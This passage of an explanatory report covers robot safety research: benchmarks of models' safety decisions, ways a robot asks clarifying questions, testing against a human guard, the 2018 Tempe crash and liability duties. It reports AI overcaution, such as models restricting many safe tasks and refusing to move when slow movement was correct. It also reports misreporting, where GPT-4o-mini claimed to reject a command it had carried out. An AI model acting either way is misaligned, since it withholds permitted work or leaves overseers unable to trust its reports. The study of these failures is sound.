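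All these results are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,092 single images and 540 sequences of frames, all from generated videos of homes, workplaces and public places. A model could proceed, refuse, ask for missing information or proceed with precautions. In the sequences, it could also recover from a mistake by itself or call a person. To get a case completely right, it had to choose the right response, identify the risk and propose a workable next action.

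| Result | Claude Opus 5.5, images / sequences | GPT-6 Astra, images / sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right type of response | 72.6% / 72.4% | 70.6% / 72.6% |
| Got the whole decision right | 56.1% / 61.5% | 55.8% / 57.2% |
| Simply proceeded when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called a person | 4.6% / 3.4% | 6.5% / 7.0% |
| Restricted a task that was safe as it stood | 49.2% / 42.1% | 41.7% / 26.3% |

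The right type of response was usually clear to people. When three other experts labelled a sample of the cases without seeing the answers, their majority choice matched the benchmark in 94.0% of the images and 91.7% of the sequences.

Both models rarely missed a danger completely. More often, they asked a needless question, added a needless precaution or refused a safe task. A warehouse robot with this fault might call the human guard about every employee carrying a box cutter.

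The models recognized that precautions were needed more often than they chose suitable ones. Claude Opus 5.5 chose to take precautions in 69.1% of the sequences that called for them. It identified the risk in 92.9% of those cases, and when it did, its plan was workable 79.8% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a fully correct answer in about 51% of the sequences that called for precautions, compared with 48% for GPT-6 Astra.

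The standard was also lenient, because a plan needed to include only half of the expected precautions. If a robot were expected to slow down and approach someone from the front, one that slowed down but approached from behind could pass.

The format may also have helped the models. They had to choose among listed responses and name the risk, which directed their attention to safety. An owner who types "question anyone you see" gives no such cue, so the same models might overlook more risks in ordinary use.

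Training a model for safety can make it overcautious. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples, which raised its rate of fully correct decisions on the sequences from 13.1% to 27.4%. But the trained model restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks, and it handed 55.6% of recoverable problems to a person, up from 7.1% before training.

### Written limits near people

Even when an engineer writes down the distance and speed, a language model may not apply them correctly. Bajrami and colleagues gave four small, inexpensive models a list of safety rules for a humanoid robot. The robot could move at no more than 30% of its top speed if a person was less than one metre away, and it had to stop if the person was less than half a metre away. Each model received 100 commands per session, with invented sensor readings.

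When someone asked for too much speed near a person, the correct response was to move at 30%. With the full conversation in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash did this an average of 1.8 times in 17 opportunities per session and mostly refused to move instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did it in three of its five sessions, but did it 13 to 15 times in the other two. A guard robot this inconsistent might approach people normally one night and refuse to come near them the next.

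GPT-4o-mini made a more dangerous mistake. With a person 0.6 metres away, it moved the robot at 50% of top speed but wrote in its reply that it had rejected the command. Anyone who checked only the replies would have missed the violation.

These models are older and weaker than those in Cui and colleagues' comparison, and a current one would probably make fewer such errors. Delay is a separate problem. The three models that ran on remote servers typically took about four to six seconds per command, and in four seconds a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 6.4 metres. Bajrami and colleagues recommend that ordinary software enforce the numeric limits, leaving the language model to handle judgements that are hard to write as numbers.

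Hansen and Xu report that Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 also halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Stopping near people is sensible for a humanoid tidying a room, but a guard robot has to go up to people. With the same default, it might stop each time it got close enough to ask its question.

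### What the guard's owner still has to provide

A strong model can probably supply many of the guard robot's missing rules without help, but usually not the facts and numbers that go with them. The middle column below is based on judgement, because the benchmarks cover hazards much better than manners.

| Unstated assumption | What a strong model probably supplies | What has to come from the site |
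|---|---|---|
| Don't go outside to question passers-by | The rule | Where the property ends and where the robot may drive |
| Don't question a cleared person again | The rule and a record of clearances | How long clearance lasts and who is on shift |
| Stop at a polite distance | A plausible number | The robot's size and braking distance, and how many people the distance should suit |
| Help someone who is lying on the floor | A rule to stay and call for help | Whom to call at night |
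| Return to each place often enough | A round number | What the goods are worth and how long a theft takes |
| Start "after hours" | A typical closing time | The real hours, holidays and the cleaners' schedule |

The three omissions that Smart and colleagues described are a poor test of this judgement, because their article has been public since 2021 and a model may have learned its answers from it. A fairer test would use a job that nobody has written about in this way.

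A model can't fill in the right-hand column from general knowledge. For example, it can't work out from its training text that the owner rents only half of the building or that the cleaners arrive at ten. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a universal set of rules for robots because rules have to fit local law, culture and administration. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that software between the model and the robot check workspace limits, distance to people, authorisation and time limits, with an independent emergency stop. Someone at the warehouse has to supply the values for most of these checks.

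A robot could ask its owner for missing values such as the stopping distance, but a capable language model may not need to ask to produce a program that runs. If a human programmer leaves the distance blank, the program may fail and someone will notice. A language model fills in one metre, so the robot works on the first night even though nobody asked the owner about the distance.

The security firm can reduce this risk by having the model list every value and rule it added to the owner's instruction. If the model writes a formula or a program for the robot to follow, an engineer can compare the list with it. A vision-language-action model produces no text to compare with the list, so the firm should keep the boundary, the stopping distance and the clearance record in separate software that can override the network.

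## Robots that ask before they act

A list of what a language model added to an instruction helps only if someone reads it and spots the mistake. A robot can instead ask its owner about an assumption. Some software uses logic to find these questions, searching for circumstances in which the task would fail. Other software uses statistics and asks whenever a model's scores leave more than one plausible action.

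### Deriving a question from a formula

Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction*, used temporal logic with a two-armed robot that sorted and stacked coloured cubes. For example, their system translates the instruction "Pick up the blue cube with your right hand" into two formulas. The first forbids the robot from picking anything up with its right hand while it sees no blue cube or the hand is full. The second, G F (pick up), requires it to keep achieving the goal.

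The software then tries to build a controller that satisfies both formulas whatever happens around the robot. It treats this as a game against an opponent who controls everything the sensors register. The opponent can win by removing the blue cube for good, because the robot may then never pick anything up. Adding that the robot sees a blue cube on the table at the start doesn't help, since the opponent can take the cube away a moment later.

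The software uses the opponent's winning moves to derive a condition that would rule them out, G F (blue cube visible), which means that the cube must keep coming back into view. A template turns the condition into a question, "Will the blue block remain within reach?" If the user says yes, the software adds the condition and tries again. In a stacking task, the robot asks whether the user will remove a block on top of the one it needs, which alerts the user to a step they may not have known they had to do.

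The robot asks whether the cube will stay, but the formula allows the cube to disappear as long as it returns. A user who planned to borrow the cube for a minute might therefore say no, although the robot could still do the task.

Boteanu and colleagues collected 60 instructions from people who had watched videos of the tasks. The system learned from these instructions and, when tested on the same ones, recovered the full meaning of 42. This result measures how well the system translated instructions, not whether users understood its questions or answered them correctly.

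The method could reveal assumptions that the guard robot's owner has never considered. If the robot must keep returning to the loading bay but can't open doors, the software would derive the condition that somebody keeps opening the door. If the robot must stay indoors and go up to everyone it sees, a pedestrian who lingers in the street makes the task impossible. The robot might then ask whether everyone it sees will be inside the building, and if the owner says no, the instructions are missing a rule.

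Without the rule to stay indoors, the robot could drive out through an open door and question the pedestrian. Because the task would be possible, the robot wouldn't ask anything before acting. The method finds assumptions the robot needs to carry out its formulas, but it can't detect when the formulas describe the wrong job.

### Tracing a conflict back to the words

Some instructions fail in any surroundings because they contradict each other. For these, Boteanu and colleagues point to earlier work, including *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, a 2013 paper by Raman, Lignos and colleagues. It describes a system that explains in ordinary language why a robot can't do a task and which words or unstated default caused the problem.

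Suppose the owner of a guard robot tells it to check the storeroom every night and never to enter the loading bay. The security firm's software adds a default rule that the robot must stay inside the building. The storeroom has two doors, one from the loading bay, which the owner has forbidden, and one from the yard, which the default rule forbids, so the robot can't reach it.

To find the cause, the software removes one rule at a time and checks whether the task becomes possible. Removing the rule about questioning people changes nothing, so that rule does not cause the conflict. Removing the order to check the storeroom, the ban on the loading bay or the default about staying indoors resolves it. The software links each formula to any sentence that produced it. The order and the ban came from the owner's sentences, but the default did not come from any sentence, so the robot can report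 that it was also assuming it must stay indoors. The owner may be willing to let it cross the yard.

### A threshold set on past examples

Language models made a different approach possible because they can propose actions and score them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system called KnowNo. A language model suggests four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model then scores each choice. The robot acts if only one choice scores above a threshold, and asks a person to choose if several do.

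The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. The developer picks a tolerated failure rate ε and collects *N* cases in which a person has marked the right action. For each case, the software computes an error, which is 1 minus the model's score for the right action. The rule is then:

- *q* = the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of the *N* errors, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up
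- Keep every action whose score is at least 1 − *q*

Suppose the security firm has nine past cases for the guard robot, in which the right action scored 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12. The error in each case is 1 minus the score. For a success rate of 80%, the rule uses the eighth smallest error, 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. For 90%, it uses the ninth, 0.88, and the threshold falls to 0.12.

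| Possible action | Score | Kept at 80% | Kept at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Someone stands behind a window** | | | |
| Go to the window and ask for a pass | 0.46 | Yes | Yes |
| Stay away and keep watching | 0.34 | Yes | Yes |
| Alert the human guard | 0.14 | No | Yes |
| Ignore the person | 0.04 | No | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | No | No |
| **Someone is packing boxes at a bench** | | | |
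| Ask for a pass | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Wait until they have finished | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| All other options together | 0.05 | No | No |

At 80%, the robot asks about the person behind the window but acts without asking at the bench. At 90%, it asks in both cases.

The rule works because, if a tenth case is of the same kind as the first nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The right action stays above the first threshold in eight of those places. A target of 95% needs at least 19 cases. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label when each task had one step and four hours when tasks had several.

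### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues prove that the robot completes at least the chosen share of new tasks. They also allow for an unlucky set of examples, so that the promise holds with 99% probability over the choice of examples. It depends on several conditions:

- New situations come from the same mix as the past examples.
- The text given to the model describes everything relevant in the scene.
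- A person answers every question correctly.
- The robot succeeds at whatever action it chooses.

The model's scores don't have to be accurate. If they are poor, the threshold drops and the robot asks more often.

The guarantee is an average over all situations. If one encounter in twenty involves somebody in the street behind a window, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet an 85% target. An owner who hears "85% reliable" would probably not expect all the failures to be of this kind.

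In one experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when both a metal and a plastic bowl were present. In another, a robot arm sorted toy food for a person, using only partial information about that person's tastes. The simpler method in the table adds options in order of score until their total score reaches a threshold. Ren and colleagues tuned this threshold so that the method would match KnowNo's planning success.

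| Method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kitchen** | | | | |
| KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simpler method | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| **Sorting food** | | | | |
| KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Simpler method | – | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |

The robot's questions clearly helped. In the kitchen, it chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. It asked a question in about two thirds of the tasks. With an older model, GPT-3.5, the plans were just as good, but the robot asked a question in 86% of the tasks.

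### Fewer questions

Later systems try to reach the same reliability with less help. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model to leave fewer actions above the threshold. They tested it in a simulated grid world with missions such as "pick up the yellow ball". At a 95% target, it needed help on 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. The same model asked much more often as the target rose:

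| Target | Steps with a question | Missions with no question |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The missions were clear, and the model had only to choose the next move, such as turning left or going forward, so its questions reflected its weakness at the task rather than vague instructions. A warehouse owner might accept a robot asking which people it should question, but would not accept it asking which way to turn.

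*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the statistics with temporal logic. It builds a formula piece by piece, querying a language model ten times for each piece and using the share of identical answers as the score. If several candidates for a piece are plausible, it consults a second model and keeps only those that are plausible under both models. If more than one is left, it asks the user. At a 99% target, adding the second model cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%, and 99.2% of the formulas were correct.

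"Correct" here means matching what the researchers had in mind. One of their test instructions was to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while" delivering a pass from a house to an office. This could mean doing both jobs at the same time, or starting the delivery only after reaching street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading and counted the second as wrong. They warn that the guarantee may fail if the person who supplied the examples and the person who later uses the robot read such instructions differently. This could happen in a warehouse where the owner labels the examples and a night guard gives the orders.

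Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, dropped the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. Their robot arm samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and uses a model to compare descriptions of those results with the instruction. If several distinct results remain plausible, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movement so that it can learn. In a task of putting a cup in one of two bins, checking the movements without a calibrated threshold raised success by 45% on clear instructions and 15% on ambiguous ones, where asking questions added a further 15%.

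### Doubts that the robot doesn't have

All these systems ask only when they detect uncertainty. KnowNo relies on the right action being among the suggestions, or on the model giving "an option not listed here" a high enough score. If the robot asks and the right action is missing, the person can stop it. But if only one action remains and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking. For example, a model that does not account for people outside the building could give "ask for a pass" a score of 0.97, and neither the owner nor the robot would detect a problem until a pedestrian complained.

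The same applies to the details of an action. The options in the guard example differ in what the robot does, not in how close it stops. The robot could therefore ask whether to approach someone, get a yes, and stop half a metre away.

A model's scores can track real ambiguity poorly. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ in one detail. For example, one asks for coffee in a ceramic mug and the other for coffee in a mug, when the kitchen has both a ceramic mug and a glass one. They tested KnowNo, two other systems based on conformal prediction and two simpler methods. The robots typically asked about nearly everything or nearly nothing, whichever instruction in the pair they received. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" often gave more accurate predictions than the conformal methods did.

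The models in that test, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), models follow a person's instructions to place pieces. GPT-5 asked by far the most questions, and almost all of the models' questions named the piece they might confuse with another. The models asked more when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but this signal was too weak to predict their mistakes reliably. *CLARA* (2026) still found that vision-language models without specific guidance overestimate how well they understand vague commands.

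A model may detect more ambiguity if it is told to look for it. Given the instruction to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", the model used by Yuan and colleagues tended to treat the user as right-handed when all the sampled movements went to the right. They therefore had it list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, before scoring the movements under each one. This made the model less overconfident. When it was allowed to reason freely step by step instead, it found ambiguity almost everywhere and sometimes asked for clarification nearly every time.

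For the guard robot, the model could list "question everyone in view" and "question everyone in the building" as separate meanings before choosing an action. It would then have a reason to ask about the window. But the same model writes the list, so any meaning it fails to generate will still be missing.

Labelling the examples can also help owners work out what they want. To mark the right action for a person seen through a window, an owner must decide how the robot should respond to people on the street, perhaps for the first time. This helps only if someone thought to include such a case.

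### The cost of a question

An owner buys a guard robot to avoid watching the warehouse, but if the robot faced 60 choices a night and asked as often as KnowNo did in the kitchen, it would ask 40 questions. People ask each other for clarification less often. Ivanova and colleagues cite figures of about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions.

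They also argue that robots should not ask some questions. A kitchen robot should ask which mug someone prefers, but not whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, because a person who wants them unwashed would say so. They are more tolerant of obvious questions about safety. By that standard, the guard robot shouldn't ask whether to stop before it hits someone, but it may ask whether to go near a person who is holding a ladder.

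Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, point out that hard questions lead to wrong or unsure replies, and then to more questions. Suppose the owner tells the robot to question "the man by the rack" and there are four men, each equally likely to be the one meant. Asking about jacket colour, if it splits them two and two, removes one of the two bits of uncertainty. Asking whether the man is wearing a hat, if it splits them three and one, removes 0.81 bits on average. The jacket question is better in theory, but the hat question may work better if the owner is looking at a grey night-vision picture.

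At night, the robot's questions may go unanswered. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) proposes that a robot can ask for clarification both when an instruction is ambiguous and when the software can't tell whether it is. That is sensible when a surgeon is standing beside the robot. In the warehouse, if the robot asks for help with 67% of its choices and a quarter of its questions go unanswered, it makes about 17% of its choices without the help that KnowNo's guarantee assumes.

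### Defaults, memory and a plan in advance

A robot can resolve some ambiguities by looking again instead of asking. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) describes a robot that both gathers new views of a scene and asks questions about it. A guard robot that can't tell which side of the glass a person is on could move two metres and look again before it wakes anyone.

When it does need an answer and gets none, it needs a default, and the cautious choice depends on the question.

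| Unanswered question | Cautious default | Cost if the default is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Should it question the person behind the window? | Stay inside, keep watching and save the video | A burglar has more time to break in |
| May this person be in the storeroom? | Keep its distance, stay in view and alert the guard | An employee feels watched |
| Is the person on the floor hurt? | Call the emergency contact | Somebody gets up for nothing |

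Doing nothing is not always cautious, as the delivery robot that waited in the middle of the Chandler police operation showed.

The costs also affect when the robot should ask. A simple rule is that it should ask when the chance of a mistake times the cost of that mistake exceeds the cost of asking. If waking the guard costs $20 and a wrong choice could cost $500, the robot should ask whenever it is more than 4% likely to be wrong. If a wrong choice would cost only $30 in lost working time, it should ask only above 67%. KnowNo's threshold treats all mistakes alike, but Ivanova and colleagues mention a 2024 extension by Lidard and colleagues that takes the risk of each action into account.

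A robot that remembers answers can ask fewer questions. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier robot that used past conversations to fill in a user's preferences. A guard robot could likewise ask once about people in the street and apply the answer every night, but it is hard to know how widely the answer applies. An owner who says "leave him alone" about a man waiting for a bus has not given permission to ignore someone who tries the door. The robot should store each answer with the circumstances in which the owner gave it, and ask again when those circumstances change.

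If the robot states its plan before the first patrol, it can ask many of its questions in the afternoon, when the owner is awake. The owner can also object to things the robot was sure about. Most owners would approve "I will go to anyone I see and ask for a pass", because it sounds like the original instruction. A plan that describes particular cases is harder to approve by mistake. If the robot says that it will go out to people on the pavement and ask the same packer for a pass on every lap, the owner will probably correct both before it leaves its charger.

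## Testing the rules against a human guard, and who answers for what was missed

An owner who hears a robot's plan can correct only the mistakes they notice. Smart and colleagues propose a check that relies less on noticing: comparing the robot's choices with those of a human guard. The robot follows the guard round the warehouse for a few nights and records its sensor data. When the guard sees someone suspicious, they press a button on the robot to mark that person as someone it should approach, then walk over to confront them. The developers later run the robot's software on the recordings. The software passes if it picks out the people the guard marked and no one else.

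The guard doesn't have to put any rule into words. A guard who walks past a window without pressing the button shows that people in the street don't count, even if nobody has asked about them.

The overall rate of agreement with the guard is a misleading score, because most encounters at night need no button press. Say the guard meets people 200 times in five nights and presses the button three times. Software that never approaches anyone would agree with the guard 197 times, or 98.5% of the time. The developers should therefore report agreement separately for the people the guard marked and for everybody else. Three marked people are too few for a reliable figure, so the security firm may have to pay actors to play burglars.

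### Single words and whole jobs

Software engineers test a program's parts separately before they test them together. For the guard robot, a test of the word "person" might use a thousand labelled images. Grimm and colleagues point out that the detector doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its misses and false alarms stay within agreed limits. They would also test each statement in the specification, such as "after detecting a person, confront them". A simple test can check whether the right actions follow in the right order. Checking that the robot does nothing it shouldn't takes more tests and is harder, because the list of unwanted actions is open-ended.

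The shadowing test covers whole behaviours. It can reveal a missing rule, which a test of the detector alone cannot.

| Level | Example | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | The detector finds people in labelled images | The robot goes after people in the street |
| Statement | The robot asks for a pass after it detects a person | With two people present, it asks only one |
| Whole behaviour | The software's choices match the guard's over five nights | Anything that didn't happen on those nights |

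A robot can also do each step well and still be mediocre overall. If it has a 95% chance of success at each of four steps (detecting an intruder, reaching them, reading the pass correctly and sending the alarm), all four succeed in 0.95⁴ of cases, or 81%, assuming the steps fail independently. That 81% only just meets the 80% target in the factory example.

Grimm and colleagues suggest running most whole-job tests in simulation, using the error rates measured for the parts, which they consider not ideal but better than nothing. They also suggest that developers share their test cases openly and add each new failure someone discovers, much as industry keeps updating its standards for cribs and car seats. They note that this comparison is limited because a robot that handles two situations correctly may still fail in one between them, whereas a steel bar of medium thickness will hold any load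 that both a thinner and a thicker bar can hold.

### What the recordings leave out

The owner told the robot to question "anyone", but the guard presses the button to mark people who look suspicious. A guard who knows the night shift by sight will mark only strangers. The recording shows whom the guard marked but not why, so the developers have to guess whether an unmarked man was a colleague, had already shown a pass, or looked respectable.

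This makes the guard's prejudices part of the standard. If the guard stops young men more readily than older ones, software that does the same will score higher than software that treats everyone alike. Grimm and colleagues recommend writing down what the task requires before choosing the test data. For the guard robot, that list might include the time, the person's location and whether they have a pass, but not their age or clothes. The firm could also have a second guard label the same recordings separately, and ask the owner to settle the cases where the guards disagree.

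The people in a recording can't respond to the robot either. They are reacting to a human guard, and the camera shows only what was visible from the guard's route. If the software would turn left where the guard turned right, there are no images of what the robot would have met. The replay can test whether the robot would approach someone, but not whether that person would have backed away from a machine 1.4 metres in front of them. It can also hide the repeated questioning described earlier. If the developers score each person once, a robot that would ask the packer for a pass twelve times a minute gets the same mark as one that asks once.

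After the replay, the firm could test these things by having the robot lead the patrol instead, while the guard walks behind with a stop button.

Later nights may also differ from the recorded ones in several ways at once, as a busy Monday with a full moon differs from the moonless Fridays in the earlier example. Three kinds of light, three sizes of crowd and two kinds of day already make 18 combinations, and a few nights with one guard will probably miss most of them. Smart and colleagues ask whether someone must collect data at every site where the robot might work, and how anyone could confirm that a simulator matches the real place. They offer the test as a way to show good faith and do not claim it proves that the robot has no semantic failures left.

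### What thirty clean nights prove

The robot's failure rate can still be high after a long run without failures. If it fails with probability *p* each night, independently of other nights, the chance of *n* nights without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot that fails one night in ten has a 4% chance of getting through thirty nights without a failure (0.9³⁰ = 0.042). If it fails one night in twenty, the chance is 21%.

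The usual 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

| Clean nights | Exact bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 365 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

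After thirty nights without a failure, the robot could still be failing about one night in ten, or roughly 36 nights a year. The shadowing test lasts only a "few nights", so a robot that passes it could still fail almost every other night.

Counting encounters instead of nights makes the result look better. Thirty nights with ten encounters each give 300 cases and an upper bound of 1% per encounter. But if the robot meets the same forty workers under the same lamps every night, the 300 cases are far from independent, and the true bound is higher.

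The nights also have to be representative. If a worker with a valid pass collapsed in the warehouse once in 2,000 nights, thirty nights would have only a 1.5% chance of including such a case. A clean run would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the robot would stay and call for help, so someone has to think of this situation and stage it.

Staged tests need fewer runs when the required detection rate is lower. To show with 95% confidence that the robot detects at least 80% of burglars, it must detect 14 out of 14 played by actors, because a robot that detects exactly 80% would do this only 4% of the time. If it misses one, it must detect 21 out of 22. These figures apply to burglars like the actors, who may be easier to find than real ones.

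If the software fails during testing, the developers will fix the fault and run the recordings again to see whether the repair has broken anything else. But they have now adjusted the software to those nights, so passing the second time doesn't count as thirty new clean nights, which would require fresh recordings.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

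The software predicted where objects would go partly by assigning them goals. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal would normally be to continue along the lane. The software could assign pedestrians near a crosswalk the goal of crossing, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It could still use their movement to predict that they would cross, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions.

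| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
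| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before it. By then, avoiding the collision required harder braking than the software's limit allowed. Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second before braking, because of false alarms. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so after that second it sounded an alert and started a plan to slow the car gently. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

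The rough test given earlier imagines the same robot with perfect knowledge of its surroundings. By that test, this was partly a sensing failure, because the system might have predicted her path if it had steadily recognised her as a pedestrian. But two design choices also contributed. The missing assumption made steady recognition essential, and the rule about discarding earlier positions removed the other way of working out that she was crossing.

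People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross between crosswalks. Uber's test drivers reported encountering this occasionally, and their training covered it, but the company had not written it into the software.

Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The 3/*n* rule would put the rate of such crashes below about one in 17,000 trips, but only if all those trips had been free of such crashes, independent and representative. Few of them can have included someone walking a bicycle across the road in the dark, and the developers were presumably changing the software throughout. The local accident record showed no sign of the danger either, since it listed no pedestrian injuries or deaths on that stretch in ten years.

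After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also gradually removed the one-second delay. These changes were possible before the crash, but someone had to see the need for them. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* reports Uber's estimate that the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

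The NTSB named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight. The agency doesn't assign legal blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

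### Four duties to explain

In American negligence law, people are at fault if they fail to take reasonable care against harm they could have foreseen. This rule is awkward to apply to robots because their makers can often say that they didn't foresee what the machine would do. Smart and colleagues answer that although developers and procurers may not control everything a robot does, they control how much they test it and what they tell each other. From this, Smart and colleagues derive four duties.

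| Duty | For the guard robot |
|---|---|
| The developer tells the procurer how the sensors may misidentify things | The laser may miss a glass door |
| The procurer states exactly what the job requires | Which people to ignore, in what light, and how many may be present |
| The developer explains how each requirement became a calculation, and how that may fail | "Outside" depends on the robot's estimate of its heading |
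| The procurer tells the end-user where the robot is safe to use and which dangers they can avoid | Don't send it into the yard |

Failing in one of these duties, or skipping a necessary test, could then count as fault. The makers may skip a test only if they can show that the harm it might prevent is too small to justify its cost. For example, if a night of testing with staged passers-by costs $1,000 and would remove a 5% risk of a $50,000 injury, the makers should run the test because it would prevent $2,500 in expected harm.

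The end-user has none of the four duties. If the warehouse owner forgets to mention the cleaners, the procurer should have asked. The owner can still be at fault for ignoring a clear warning, for example by using the robot outdoors after the firm said not to.

A warning is enough only if people can follow it. Smart and colleagues say that when people can't, the procurer must make the product safe anyway or not release it. Their example is a car that expects its driver to take over suddenly. The investigators in Tempe similarly found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they do worse the more reliable the system is. A security firm that tells the night guard to watch the robot's video for mistakes is relying on the guard to do something people do poorly.

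The third duty has a gap, because a developer can't explain an assumption they haven't noticed. Most of the programmers in the bankruptcy experiment were ready to publish tools that gave wrong advice, and they would have described those tools honestly. A court could still ask what a careful developer should have noticed, but it is easy to exaggerate how much that is after an accident, when everyone knows which test was missing.

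### Teaching people where robots fail

These duties help only if the people who receive an explanation can use it. In *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems* (2023), Balali, Hudspeth, Grimm and colleagues tested whether people learn to predict a robot's failures by causing them.

For navigation, participants used a tabletop model of a hospital and a small 3D-printed robot, with a tablet displaying what the robot's laser would measure. They saw the laser give the same readings in two different corridors, which is how a robot gets lost, and miss a glass door and a table with thin legs. For object detection, they moved a camera and a lamp until the software no longer found a wet-floor sign. Other participants saw the same material as videos on a website. Before and after, everyone looked at pictures of situations, picked the ones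 in which the robot would fail, and chose a reason and a remedy.

The hands-on sessions improved people's predictions about navigation, and worked better than the videos. Balali and colleagues note that having an experimenter in the room may have made people pay more attention, though they think the effect was too strong to be explained by that alone. There was less to teach about object detection, because people could already recognise the pictures that the software would get wrong, even though most had said beforehand that they were unfamiliar with the technology.

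People may therefore know more about a robot's limits than they can say when asked in general terms. A security firm would probably learn more by showing the owner a photo of a dim aisle with a person half hidden behind a crate than by asking when the detector might fail.

But all the failures in this experiment were sensing failures. Nobody had to predict that a robot with perfect sensors would question the same packer all night. The capture-the-flag test, in which people overlooked ways that a specification could go wrong, suggests that predicting this kind of failure is much harder. Pictures might help with that too, if the owner sees the packer at the bench and has to say what the robot will do next, but the experiment didn't test this.

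### Paying without proof of fault

If everyone has tested and explained the robot reasonably well and it still hurts somebody, a system based on fault leaves the injured person to bear the loss. Under strict liability, the maker pays whether or not anyone was careless. The law professor David Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, gives four reasons to apply it to driverless cars:

- People hurt through no fault of their own deserve compensation.
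- The makers can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices.
- Nobody has to pay lawyers and experts to search for a fault that they may never find.
- Companies can plan better, and innovate more, under a predictable rule.

He proposes this only for accidents that nobody can reasonably trace to a human mistake or a defect. In his example, the designers have programmed a car to steer into a wall rather than hit a pedestrian, but it brakes gently instead and injures her. No part has failed, and she would struggle to prove that a better design existed. For ordinary defects, Vladeck thinks existing product liability law works well enough. If the same failure keeps happening, courts can infer a defect even when engineers can't find one.

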